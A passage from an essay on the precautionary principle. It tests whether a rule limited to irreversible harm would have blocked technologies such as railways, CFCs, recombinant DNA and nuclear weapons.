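Wildavsky's steam engine and the railways, antibiotics and aeroplanes on the *spiked* list would easily pass a rule limited to irreversible harm. Thalidomide would pass too, so ordinary rules would still have to deal with harms of that kind. The original objection, that precaution would have blocked useful technologies, therefore fails against this narrower rule, though it still works against a rule that forbids all harm.

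A rule that requires some evidence of a threat also can't protect against a danger that no one has thought of. When Midgley's team developed CFCs, nobody had grounds to suspect that they would damage the ozone layer. Nor would anyone have had grounds to suspect the bromine compounds that Crutzen thought could have caused a global catastrophe.

Recombinant DNA is a hard case for a rule reserved for irreversible harm. Even a bad epidemic would probably have left survivors able to recover, so on a strict reading the rule wouldn't have applied. But Chargaff and Sinsheimer feared something much larger, and in 1976 a cautious regulator might have agreed with them. People who worry about a technology will always be tempted to describe its worst outcome as unrecoverable, so the regulator needs to ask what would prevent recovery, and to keep asking as the evidence changes.

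Nuclear arsenals are the only technology in the table that such a bar would probably have stopped for good, and many people would see that as an advantage. But the bar would have made little difference unless the United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted it, and in 1946 they couldn't agree on the terms.
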